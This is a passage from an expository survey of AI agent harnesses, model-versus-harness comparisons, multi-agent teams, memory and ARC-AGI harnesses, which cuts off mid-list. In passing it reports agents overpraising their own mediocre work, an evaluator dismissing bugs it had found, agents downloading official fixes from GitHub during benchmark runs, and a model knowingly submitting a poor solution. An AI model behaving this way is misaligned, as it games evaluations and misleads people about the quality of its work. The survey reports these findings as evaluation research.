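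Other builders think that a good part of the harness will remain. The software engineer Addy Osmani argues in *Agent Harness Engineering* that a decent model in a great harness beats a great model in a bad one. His *Long-running Agents* estimates that a developer can build a working long-running agent in an evening, and that most of what Google and Anthropic have turned into products is the work of making the agent's basic loop recoverable, secure and observable. Ash Prabaker and Andrew Wilson, drawing on their work in Anthropic's Applied AI team, make a related case in a talk for the AI Engineer conference series. They say the harness keeps the agent going, preserves its progress and determines whether the result works, and that it has to change as models improve.

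The argument for a lasting harness is strongest for sandboxes, permissions, stored state and verification, because a model's weights only determine what text comes next. Sandboxes and permission rules have to hold even when the model makes a mistake or an attacker tricks it, so something outside the model must enforce them. Notes must be saved to disk to survive a crash. A model can predict whether a test will pass, but confirming it requires running the test.

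The smallest harnesses keep most of this. The 100 lines of mini-SWE-agent cover only the agent itself, and the project has more code for the environment, the connection to the model and the script that starts a run. Vercel's two-tool agent works inside a sandbox and sends its requests through a service that routes and records them. Most of the parts that builders did remove, such as the sprints and the context resets, guided the model's work or made up for its weaknesses.

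Only part of verification can move from the harness into the model. Rajasekaran found that agents confidently praised their own mediocre work, and that making a separate evaluator sceptical was much easier than making the generator critical of itself. At first, the evaluator still dismissed real bugs it had found, and he needed several rounds of prompt changes to fix this. A model could learn this kind of judgement, and Opus 4.6 seems to have learned some of it. Similarly, in Shah and Kathrotia's tests, a stronger model no longer needed the check that stopped a weaker one from finishing without changing any code. But the harness has to provide the browser that the evaluator clicks through and the machine that runs the tests.

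Ben Sghaier and colleagues' study offers only weak evidence on which parts of a harness are worth having. It compared changes in ten components of Qwen Code with the agent's results, and found that security fixes correlated with lower token use and growth in context management with higher use. That would fit the view that the protective parts of a harness last and the parts that manage the model's context do not. But the correlations are only about 0.35, and the p-values in the tables match those of a single test, without the correction for multiple testing that the paper describes. Ten components, nine measures of change and three outcomes give up to 270 correlations. About 13 of those would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, and the paper reports five in one analysis and six in the other.

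Results from 2024 give some support to Osmani's claim about decent models in great harnesses. With SWE-agent's interface, Claude 3 Opus solved 13.0% of 300 tasks and GPT-4 Turbo solved 18.0%, but GPT-4 Turbo solved only 11.0% with a plain shell. Opus's lead over GPT-4 Turbo in the plain shell was six tasks, which could be chance. In the more recent *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the choice among three competent harnesses explained far less of the variation in success than the choice of model, but Osmani was comparing great harnesses with bad ones.

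Much of the dispute comes from measuring different things. Osmani describes the engineering that a dependable product needs, while the mini-SWE-agent group describes benchmark scores. SWE-bench does not score refusing a dangerous command or recovering after a crash. A harness can therefore stay large and expensive while its lead over a 100-line loop shrinks, and the lead is what matters for forecasting AI capability. Sandboxes and command execution will always be necessary, but the minimal baseline harness already includes them, so their necessity is no reason to expect further gains from them.

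Rajasekaran expects new gains anyway. He thinks better models make more ambitious harnesses possible, so the set of useful designs changes without shrinking. For example, his earlier harness relied on the user to write a detailed specification, while the planner in his new one wrote it from a short request. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* takes the same view of better models. Rajasekaran's evidence comes from a handful of applications, but Hu and colleagues' results on newer, more open-ended benchmarks also support it.

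## The same model under different harnesses

Two analyses from 2026 compared the same models in different harnesses, on far more tasks than most builders tried, and their results seem to conflict. In one, based on a public leaderboard, the choice of harness explained more of the differences between agents than the choice of model did. In the other, METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, found that Claude Code and Codex did no better than its own general-purpose harnesses.

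### Eighteen models on a public leaderboard

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which reports both the accuracy and the cost of AI agents, in *Just a Wrapper?*. Their data cover 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek on eight benchmarks, including bug fixing, web browsing and airline customer service. HAL typically runs each model in both a specialist harness for the benchmark and a generalist harness. In the generalist harness, the model takes every action by writing Python code, including web searches.

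They fitted a formula to the scores:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × ln(price) + benchmark effect + extra effect

Here p is the success rate and price is what the run cost. The benchmark effect is a number for each benchmark that adjusts for its difficulty. Without the extra effect, the formula had an adjusted R² of 0.519, so price and benchmark explained about half of the variation in scores. Gundlach and colleagues then fitted it twice more, once with a number for each model as the extra effect and once with a number for each harness. Adding the harnesses raised the adjusted R² more than adding the models did.

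The formula favours the harness in two ways, so this result doesn't mean that the harness matters more than the model for what an agent can do. Expensive models tend to score higher, so the price term already accounts for part of the model's contribution. Each model also gets a single number for all its benchmarks, so one that is good at coding and bad at browsing gets an average, while most harnesses appear on only one benchmark and get a number that fits it.

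In the strongest cases, moving from the generalist harness to a specialist one gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so that saving would equal roughly two years of progress. Like a compute-equivalent gain, this conversion depends heavily on which cases are chosen. The hundredfold figure also comes from plots of the best combinations of price and accuracy in each harness, so it may compare different models.

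The specialist harness for ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific programming tasks, consistently made models cheaper to run and more accurate. The one for GAIA, whose questions require web searches and reading files, improved some models but made others less accurate, more expensive or both. The ranking of models on GAIA also changed so much that any two had only a 58% chance of keeping their order, compared with 50% if the order were random.

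Gundlach and colleagues call their analysis a first pass and say that Claude Opus analyzed the data under their guidance. They caution that the specialist harnesses may fit their benchmarks too closely to work well elsewhere. The size of every gain also depends on the baseline, and almost any harness would look impressive against a model without tools. They have no data over time, so they can't tell whether harnesses have been improving or how much room for improvement remains. If little remains, they expect short-term gains as developers converge on the best designs, and little after that. They guess that harnesses will stay as important as they are now or become more so.

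### Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench

One of HAL's benchmarks, CORE-Bench, gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. HAL's developers had written a specialist harness for it, CORE-Agent, in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 42% of the tasks. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told them that the model did far better in Claude Code. They checked and got 78%, as they reported in December 2025 in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. They also gave figures for three other Claude models:

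| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% | about −0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | 0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | 1.59 |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 45 tasks, which would give each score a standard error of about seven points. Opus 4.1's higher score with CORE-Agent could therefore be chance, but the 36-point jump for Opus 4.5 is far too large to be. The post's title refers to a higher score of 95%, which Opus 4.5 reached after the developers accepted answers that the automatic grader had wrongly rejected and removed one impossible task. That last increase came from better grading, so it isn't evidence about the harness.

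The developers suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may hinder stronger ones. If the second explanation is right, much of the 36 points would come from how badly CORE-Agent suited the newer model. Running Opus 4.5 in a minimal harness would help to separate the two, because it would remove both CORE-Agent's instructions and any advantage from tuning for Claude Code.

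### Token use and cost

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, also reports large differences in token use alongside small differences in accuracy. Vats and Golev ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Each model attempted each task once in each harness. For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and the largest gap was barely distinguishable from chance. But tokens per solved task, including those used on failures, differed by a factor of about 40. Qwen used 28,000 in Goose, 841,000 in OpenHands and 1,148,000 in OpenCode.

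Goose's figure looks too low to be a count of everything the model read. It works out to about 13,500 tokens per attempt over 18 turns, or roughly 750 per turn. A harness that resends the whole conversation each turn would normally use many times that. The totals for OpenHands and OpenCode include cached tokens, repeated input that the provider stores and usually charges less for. Goose reported only a total, with no breakdown. Vats and Golev say differences in token accounting probably contributed to the 40-fold ratio, though they still consider it robust. OpenHands and OpenCode, which they counted the same way, differed by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8.

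*Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared the model makers' own harnesses with a neutral one called deepagents. Arjmandi's cost calculation assumed that every harness treated cached tokens alike, so he overstated the cost of most deepagents runs by five to eight times. He found the error after publishing and issued a correction. In the corrected figures, deepagents costs 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's harness with Claude Opus 4.8, and about 1.2 times as much as Codex with GPT-5.5. But 58 runs on the Anthropic account left no usage record. Depending on where that spending belongs, the ratio for Opus could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, so Arjmandi can't say which harness was cheaper with Opus.

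*What Does a Harness Buy?* has the most careful cost figures, pricing cached input, new input and output separately at each vendor's list price for Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper model, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, and each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

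The cost of a run depends on how much text the harness sends before the work starts, how much of the conversation it keeps, and how many steps the model takes. Claude Code sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three harnesses, because the model took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code, and the conversation grew with each step. So a harness that is cheap with one model can be expensive with another. Between competent harnesses, a cost difference of up to about 4 times looks more believable than 40 times.

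### METR's test of Claude Code and Codex

METR reports a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. METR fits a curve to the model's success on tasks of different lengths and finds where it crosses 50%.

Most of METR's measurements use either a plain ReAct loop or a more elaborate harness called Triframe. Before each action in Triframe, one helper proposes a strategy, several others suggest actions, and a third group rates them. The harness then carries out the highest-rated action. Many people suspected that METR was underestimating models by not using Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had put much more work into. METR published a test of this in February 2026.

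METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, then compared the results with its existing measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Preliminary runs suggested that these were the better of METR's two harnesses for each model, which made them a strong baseline for the commercial products. METR also read the transcripts of tasks on which the products did much worse, corrected some answers that the grader had rejected because of stray spaces, and checked the runs for cheating.

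METR used a bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data, to see how much chance could have affected the result. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is nearly a tie. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe but isn't conclusive. METR had also tried Claude Code or Codex with a few earlier models, starting with Claude Sonnet 3.7 in April 2025, and had not seen major improvements.

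The token budgets may have been too small for the commercial products. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens and GPT-5 had 16 million, whichever harness they ran in. Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by the end of its budget. METR then repeated that measurement with 32 million tokens, and the time horizon barely changed, though METR calls this figure preliminary.

The test has other limitations. METR used GPT-5, although OpenAI also had a version called GPT-5-Codex that may be better suited to Codex. METR doubts that this version would more than double the time horizon. Even a doubling would equal about four months of progress, based on the doubling time of about 131 days that METR (2026) gives for models since 2023 on the expanded set of tasks it introduced in January. METR also says that its adaptations of the two products were rough, and that small changes, such as telling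 the agent not to give up early, could bring moderate gains.

The harnesses may also differ in quality even though the test found no significant difference. A better harness can only improve results on tasks that are neither too easy nor impossible for the model, and METR acknowledges that its current set has relatively few tasks the newest models can't do. The February test is good evidence against a very large advantage for Claude Code and Codex, but weak evidence against a modest one.

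### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the two analyses treat cost. Gundlach and colleagues compared scores at equal prices, while METR gave every agent a large budget and measured only what it could finish. A harness that reaches the same score for a quarter of the money would stand out in the leaderboard analysis but make no difference in METR's test. METR's approach is better suited to forecasting what the best AI systems can do when money is no obstacle. Someone choosing an agent for everyday work would care about both cost and capability.

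The baselines also differed. HAL's generalist harness has to handle every kind of task through Python code. CORE-Agent may have held Opus 4.5 back. METR's results give this some support, because Opus 4.5 did as well in a plain loop that wasn't tuned for it as it did in Claude Code. But METR used different tasks, so Anthropic's tuning could still have helped on CORE-Bench.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in ReAct and in two harnesses that separate planning from action. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% in the better of the other two, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault. Counting those runs as failures halved the gap. But ReAct had a web browser and no text editor, while the other two had web search and a text editor. For Opus, the paper's regression gave those two harnesses nearly the same advantage over ReAct (1.20 and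 1.29 in log-odds). That is what one would expect if their shared tools mattered more than how they organised the work, though planning could also explain it.

A harness can also score badly because it isn't properly connected to the benchmark. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compared seven harnesses on bug fixing with three models and found substantial differences, with the Hermes Agent harness ahead on all three models. But according to *What Does a Harness Buy?*, one harness in that benchmark scored 19.1% with a basic connection and 73.4% with a full one. Improving the connection can therefore add more than 50 points, but only once.

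When both harnesses are competent, accuracy usually differs by only a few points. *What Does a Harness Buy?* ran seven models on the 45 hardest usable tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four of them on another 445. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. The study also reran the same model in the same harness, which few comparisons do. On the hardest tasks, swapping the harness typically changed the result on 13% of tasks, the same share as a rerun, while swapping the model changed 26%.

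In early runs of this comparison with internet access, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official fix from GitHub. The study discarded those runs and cut off the network. Studies that allow internet access may partly measure how easily an agent can look up the answer.

Arjmandi avoided this problem by using mostly private tasks. Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of 80 tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in Codex and 54.4% in deepagents. With Opus, Anthropic's harness was 9 points behind deepagents on the 61 tasks from real codebases but 24 points ahead on the 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs a new test. He also included many tasks because the two companies' own agents had disagreed on them, so the averages don't describe a typical set of tasks.

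Some large differences between good harnesses remain, but they depend on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. One likely cause is that when a response hit the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, while OpenCode ended the attempt. This happened in 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks but less than 2 points ahead on the rest. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses and found that picking the best harness for each model, instead of one for all, improved results on held-out tasks in all 20 random splits of its data. Matching harnesses to models therefore helps, but the best match has to be found again for each new model.

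Finally, Claude Code and Codex are built for users who check in on the work, but METR's agents ran without one. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do further work, with no user there to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once noticed only at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A user might have sent it back. In Arjmandi's study, 22 of the 81 runs that hit the 20-minute limit had already produced a correct fix, which a person watching could have accepted before stopping the agent. Tests of unattended agents can't measure how much a harness helps with this kind of supervision.

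### Whether the gap has narrowed

The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares two SWE-bench scores over time, that of the strongest model in a simple ReAct harness and that of the strongest model in the best harness outside developers had built by then. The gap was largest in late 2024, when the better harness raised the average success rate by almost 40% (the wording could mean either percentage points or a proportional rise). For most of the period, a new model in the simple harness did not match the previous generation's best agent.

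The gap then narrowed, and AISI says its latest results, which cover models released up to October 2025, show "signs of convergence". It doesn't know why. Harnesses may be adding less to stronger models, scores may be nearing the benchmark's ceiling, or developers may not yet have built good harnesses for the newest models. SWE-bench's faulty tests make the second explanation a serious possibility. The comparison probably also overstates how much harnesses help, because the best of many outside designs include some that were lucky or closely fitted to the benchmark.

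*What Does a Harness Buy?* avoids part of this problem in one small experiment that keeps a recent model fixed and changes the age of the harness. It tested Claude Opus 5 on the 45 hardest tasks, using both the current Claude Code and a release from a year earlier, and the two scores differed by at most one task. Removing the file-editing tools or the shell made just as little difference. With only 45 tasks, the experiment could easily miss a gain of ten points, but its result agrees with the flat scores over 35 releases of Qwen Code.

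The gap between harnesses may not narrow on harder tasks as models improve. Starace predicted before collecting his data that stronger models would depend less on their harness. This was true of Claude models on the easier GAIA questions, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. The difference in tools inflates some of these gaps. High scores on the easier questions also leave less room for a gap, so a narrowing gap on an ageing benchmark such as SWE-bench could mean only that its tasks have become easy for the newest models.

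## Teams of agents and stored memory

Most of the harnesses compared so far run one agent in one growing conversation. A team instead splits the work among several copies of a model, each with its own conversation. Stored memory keeps information outside the conversation, so the agent can remove it from its context and fetch it later. Both let a system use more information than fits in one context window. It is less clear how much either improves an agent that already works well.

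### How teams divide the work

In one common design, a lead agent breaks the task into parts, gives each part to a worker, and combines the workers' reports. The workers can run at the same time and don't talk to each other.

Another design gives the whole task to several independent agents and combines their answers, often by majority vote. Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is then right 64.8% of the time. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy to 35.2%. Voting has no effect if all three agents make the same mistakes.

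In a debate, the agents read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The final answer comes from a vote or from merging their answers.

Every message between agents uses tokens. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts each message twice, because one agent writes it and another reads it. The lead agent's context window also limits the size of the team. With a window of 200,000 tokens and reports of 5,000 tokens each, a lead agent can read at most 40 reports.

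### A study of 260 configurations

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team, with the same tools and prompts: independent agents, a lead agent with workers, a debate, and a hybrid in which a lead agent's workers could also talk to each other. The harness joined the independent agents' outputs together without a vote. One model was unavailable for two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and setup.

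| Benchmark | Single agent | Lead agent with workers | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (a junior analyst's work) | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | about 32% | about 21% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | about 56% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixing) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
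| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |

The lead agent's team scored 80.8% higher than the single agent on the finance tasks. A question about a merger splits naturally into regulatory news, company filings and effects on operations, which three workers can research at once. The single agent researched them one after another and covered less material.

On PlanCraft, whose steps depend on each other, every team design lowered the score by 39% to 70%. A single agent makes a diorite wall by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into place and crafting it. In one team, the lead agent assigned one worker to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third to do the crafting. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and the messages about them used up tokens.

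Averaged over all benchmarks and team designs, the change was −0.3%.

The finance gain may partly reflect the extra work teams did. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of steps, but a single agent took 7.2 turns on average, while a team with a lead agent took 27.7. They also say they matched reasoning tokens, but elsewhere they report that teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent.

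The study's error amplification factors, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents under a lead agent, are estimates from transcripts of the extra work caused by failures between agents. They don't count wrong answers. Independent agents failed 63.0% of tasks on average, only 1.18 times the 53.4% rate for single agents. The amplification factor also didn't predict success once the regression included the other measures of coordination (p = 0.66).

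A lead agent's checks still seem to catch some mistakes. Teams with a lead agent contradicted themselves in 9.1% of cases, compared with 12.3–18.7% for the baseline, and omitted earlier information in 8.3%, compared with 15.8–25.2%. The hybrid design introduced misunderstandings and conflicts between agents, which occurred in 12.4% of cases.

More agents also brought diminishing returns. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents and then fell, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a team with a lead agent gained little beyond five agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar limit for building web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents and then rose, but the team's total kept rising as agents were added, so smaller teams used fewer tokens overall.

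### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also estimated the single-agent score above which extra agents stop helping. In their regression, the effect of adding agents depends on the single agent's score P:

effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 × P

P is measured in standard deviations from its average, so the effect reaches zero when P is 0.040 / 0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above average. The paper converts this to a score of about 45%.

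The location of that point is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and the −0.236 is no longer statistically significant in a test that accounts for there being only six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues call this saturation their most robust finding, but the only term that remains significant after both of their statistical corrections is the direct effect of the single agent's score. That effect is positive and mostly reflects that teams do better on tasks where single agents also score higher.

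Their averages fit the rule only loosely. On Workbench, where the single agent scored well above 45%, debate still raised the score from 62.9% to 66.4%. On Terminal-Bench, where the single agent scored well below 45%, adding a lead agent lowered the score. The rule did better in a separate check, predicting the direction of the best team's gain in 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairs, though each pair had only 20 tasks.

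Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the threshold on customer service with six small models, including Gemini 3 Flash and two from the Qwen3.5 family. They registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 simulated conversations. In the agent team, a lead agent talked to the customer, a second agent read and changed the database, and a third advised on company policy.

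They first had to avoid a statistical trap. When a single agent gets lucky, its score goes up and the team's apparent gain over it goes down. Gains therefore seem to shrink as single-agent scores rise, even if ability makes no difference. If λ is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real ability, and β is the true slope, the measured slope tends towards

λβ − (1 − λ).

When λ = 0.8, the measured slope is −0.2 even if there is no true effect. To avoid this bias, Yang and Shi measured each model's ability by its scores on other kinds of customer service.

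The team's output-token limit was four times the 75th percentile of the single agent's use per conversation. The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and domain that passed the basic checks, and tied in the other. The average change in the main analysis was −28 points, with a 95% interval from −44 to −12. In the two cases where the single agent was clearly below 45%, and the rule therefore predicted a gain, the team's scores fell from 32.7% to 19.3% and from 34.0% to 12.0%. Without a limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens as the typical single agent. It remains unclear whether stronger models lose more from teams, because the interval for that slope, −1.51 to 0.68, includes zero.

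A design flaw makes this weaker evidence against teams in general. Only the database agent had the tool descriptions, so the lead agent planned without them, and just a quarter of its orders to change records were carried out exactly as written. Showing the lead agent the descriptions raised this to 13 of 18 orders in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the full experiment. The results also depended on which model played the customer. Switching to the benchmark's default simulator turned the tie into a 10-point gain for the team.

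### Anthropic's research system

The best-known case for teams is Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), which describes Claude's Research feature. A lead agent plans the search and typically starts three to five subagents in parallel. Each searches the web in its own context window and returns condensed findings. The lead agent then decides whether to search further, and a final agent adds citations.

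A multi-agent system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system divided up the companies, while the single agent worked slowly through one search at a time and failed.

Anthropic did not hold computation equal, and it attributes most of the advantage to using more tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. A single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget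 did.

Dividing the work well took a lot of prompt writing. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent asked only for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. Anthropic also warned that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, which fits the slight losses Kim and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified.

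With 2026 models, teams still raised scores on BrowseComp, but by less for the stronger model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports 74.01% for the best single agent and 82.07% for a team. Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 are 83.73% and 86.57%. Sonnet's gain was also larger in log-odds (0.47, against 0.23 for Opus), so the benchmark's ceiling doesn't account for the whole difference. Anthropic marked nine of Sonnet's single-agent answers wrong for reaching unintended solutions, but this lowered its single-agent score by only 0.7 points. Sonnet's team scored below a single Opus agent.

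A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, has matched the Opus team. It scored 86.9% on BrowseComp with 226,000 tokens per task, while Opus 4.6 scored 83.7% with 1.11 million, according to *Claude Opus 4.6*, a page of notes that compares the two models. The newer model seems to have absorbed the team's gain, but only Mythos Preview's own score in a team could show whether that gain had shrunk.

### Teams and single agents with equal computation

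Teams do less well in comparisons that hold computation equal. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single agents and teams the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require linking several facts, and the single agents matched or beat the teams. The paper's theoretical argument is that a worker's report can't contain more information about the question than the material the worker read, so each message may lose some. Teams can still do better when a long or noisy context stops a single agent from using all the information in it.

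*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) turns this trade-off into a calculation by multiplying the chances of success at each step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent gets each of its first 20 steps right with probability 0.99, but only 0.97 for the next 20, because the conversation has become long. It finishes the task with probability

0.99^20 × 0.97^20 ≈ 0.44.

If two agents take 20 steps each, both keep the higher accuracy of 99% per step, and the chance that all 40 steps succeed is 0.99^40 ≈ 0.67. But the handoff between them may lose something important. If the handoff succeeds 80% of the time, the pair finishes the task 54% of the time, which is better than the single agent. If it succeeds less than about 66% of the time, the single agent is better. The calculation assumes that steps fail independently, so it overstates how much the single agent loses when failures cluster on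 hard tasks.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* used measurements from single-agent and handoff runs to predict which design would do better on a bookkeeping task, and its prediction for the divided system was within 9 points of the actual success rate. This approach explains the pattern across benchmarks better than the 45% threshold does. A stronger model usually stays accurate over a longer conversation, so a fresh agent can add less. But some research tasks involve far more text than any one conversation can hold.

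### Cost per solved task

A team can solve more tasks and still cost more per solved task. The finance scores from Kim and colleagues illustrate this when combined with their average number of turns across benchmarks and a hypothetical price of 10 cents a turn.

| For 100 finance tasks | Single agent | Lead agent with workers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 34.9 | 63.1 |
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 27.7 |
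| Total cost | $72 | $277 |
| Cost per solved task | $2.06 | $4.39 |

The team costs 3.8 times as much to run and 2.1 times as much per solved task. The extra 28.2 tasks it solves cost $205, or $7.27 each, so the team is worth using only if a solved task is worth more than that. Someone who used the team's average cost of $4.39 per solved task as the threshold would use the team too often.

The single agent could also spend the extra money on more attempts. Three attempts per task would cost $216 for the 100 tasks. If the attempts failed independently and a reliable check picked out any correct answer, they would solve 72% of the tasks (1 − 0.651³), which beats the team for less money. Both assumptions are optimistic, since an agent tends to fail repeatedly on the same tasks and an analyst's report has no simple automatic check. But a team should still beat this alternative before anyone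 credits its gain to cooperation.

Whether a team improves on a strong single agent therefore depends on the task. A team can help when the work splits into separate searches, as in finance and web research, though Anthropic's figures suggest that the gain shrinks as the model improves. When each step depends on the one before, adding a team to a good agent usually lowers its score.

### Compaction, notes and retrieval

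A team gives each agent a smaller conversation, while memory lets one agent keep working after its conversation has become too long. In compaction, the harness has the model summarise the conversation when it nears the limit, then continues from the summary. The agent can also keep notes in files, recording a plan, its progress or lessons for later, and reread them when needed. In retrieval, the harness searches a larger store, such as past conversations or company documents, and adds the closest matches to the prompt.

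These methods can work together. Anthropic's lead research agent saves its plan to memory at the start because the harness truncates contexts longer than 200,000 tokens. The system's agents also search repeatedly, adapting to what they have found, rather than retrieving the passages most similar to the question just once.

Compaction saves tokens because it shortens what the harness resends on every turn. If a task takes 100 turns and each turn adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100), or about 10.1 million tokens, without compaction. Replacing the conversation with a 10,000-token summary whenever it reaches 50,000 tokens cuts the total to about 3.1 million, including the tokens read to write the summaries. The saving in money is smaller because cached input is cheaper.

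How removing text from an agent's context affects scores depends on whether the agent will need that text later. Shortening old outputs may have helped SWE-agent, and shortening them while adding a status line may have helped Shah and Kathrotia's harness. Both were fixing bugs, where an agent can reopen a file if it needs to. Compression lowered Qwen3.7-Max's score on ProgramBench, apparently by removing requirements. A file listing the requirements might have prevented this, but Hu and colleagues didn't report testing one.

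The controlled evidence for notes comes from *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, where a ledger and a file of lessons helped a small model when used together. None of these experiments compared a specialised retrieval system with a plain folder of files, so they are not evidence that a more elaborate memory store beats simple notes. Gu argues that storage is the easy part, and that the harder problem is choosing what to keep and retrieving it at the right moment without bringing back stale or contaminated information. He also considers memory one of the easiest parts of a harness to isolate, so it should be feasible to test different stores with the same model and tasks.

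Agents may still need stored memory even with larger context windows. Gu cites evidence that models' attention weakens over long inputs and that they favour material near the beginning or end. Keeping the full history can therefore hurt performance even when it fits in the window. Better models do remove some of the need, as Rajasekaran's context resets became unnecessary with Opus 4.5.

The value of memory thus depends on the length of the task and on which details matter later. On a short task, the full history fits in the context window, so compaction can only save tokens or reduce distraction. On a task that outgrows the window, the first workable form of memory can let an agent finish when it would otherwise fail. A better memory system could then help further only by choosing more accurately what to keep, and the experiments so far don't show whether that gain is large or soon runs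 out.

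## ARC-AGI puzzles: hand-built harnesses and the models that caught up

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether a system can work out rules it hasn't seen before. The ARC Prize Foundation, founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, runs them and verifies scores on unpublished tasks. On ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, an independent researcher's harness beat every standalone model by a wide margin, but a newer model overtook it within days. On ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version, much of what harnesses add is memory.

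### Land's system for ARC-AGI-2

Each ARC-AGI-2 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid in at most two guesses. In one task, some shapes look like spaceships with coloured particles at the exhaust end, and the rule moves the particles to the nose. People take an average of about five minutes per task, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and each task was solved by at least two human testers.

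Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes the harness that topped the verified leaderboard on 3 February 2026. It works in three stages:

1. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 independently produce up to 29 candidate answers, 21 of them from GPT-5.2. Some candidates come from reading the grids as text, some from a picture of them, and some from a program that the model writes to carry out the rule. If the early candidates largely agree, the harness skips the rest.
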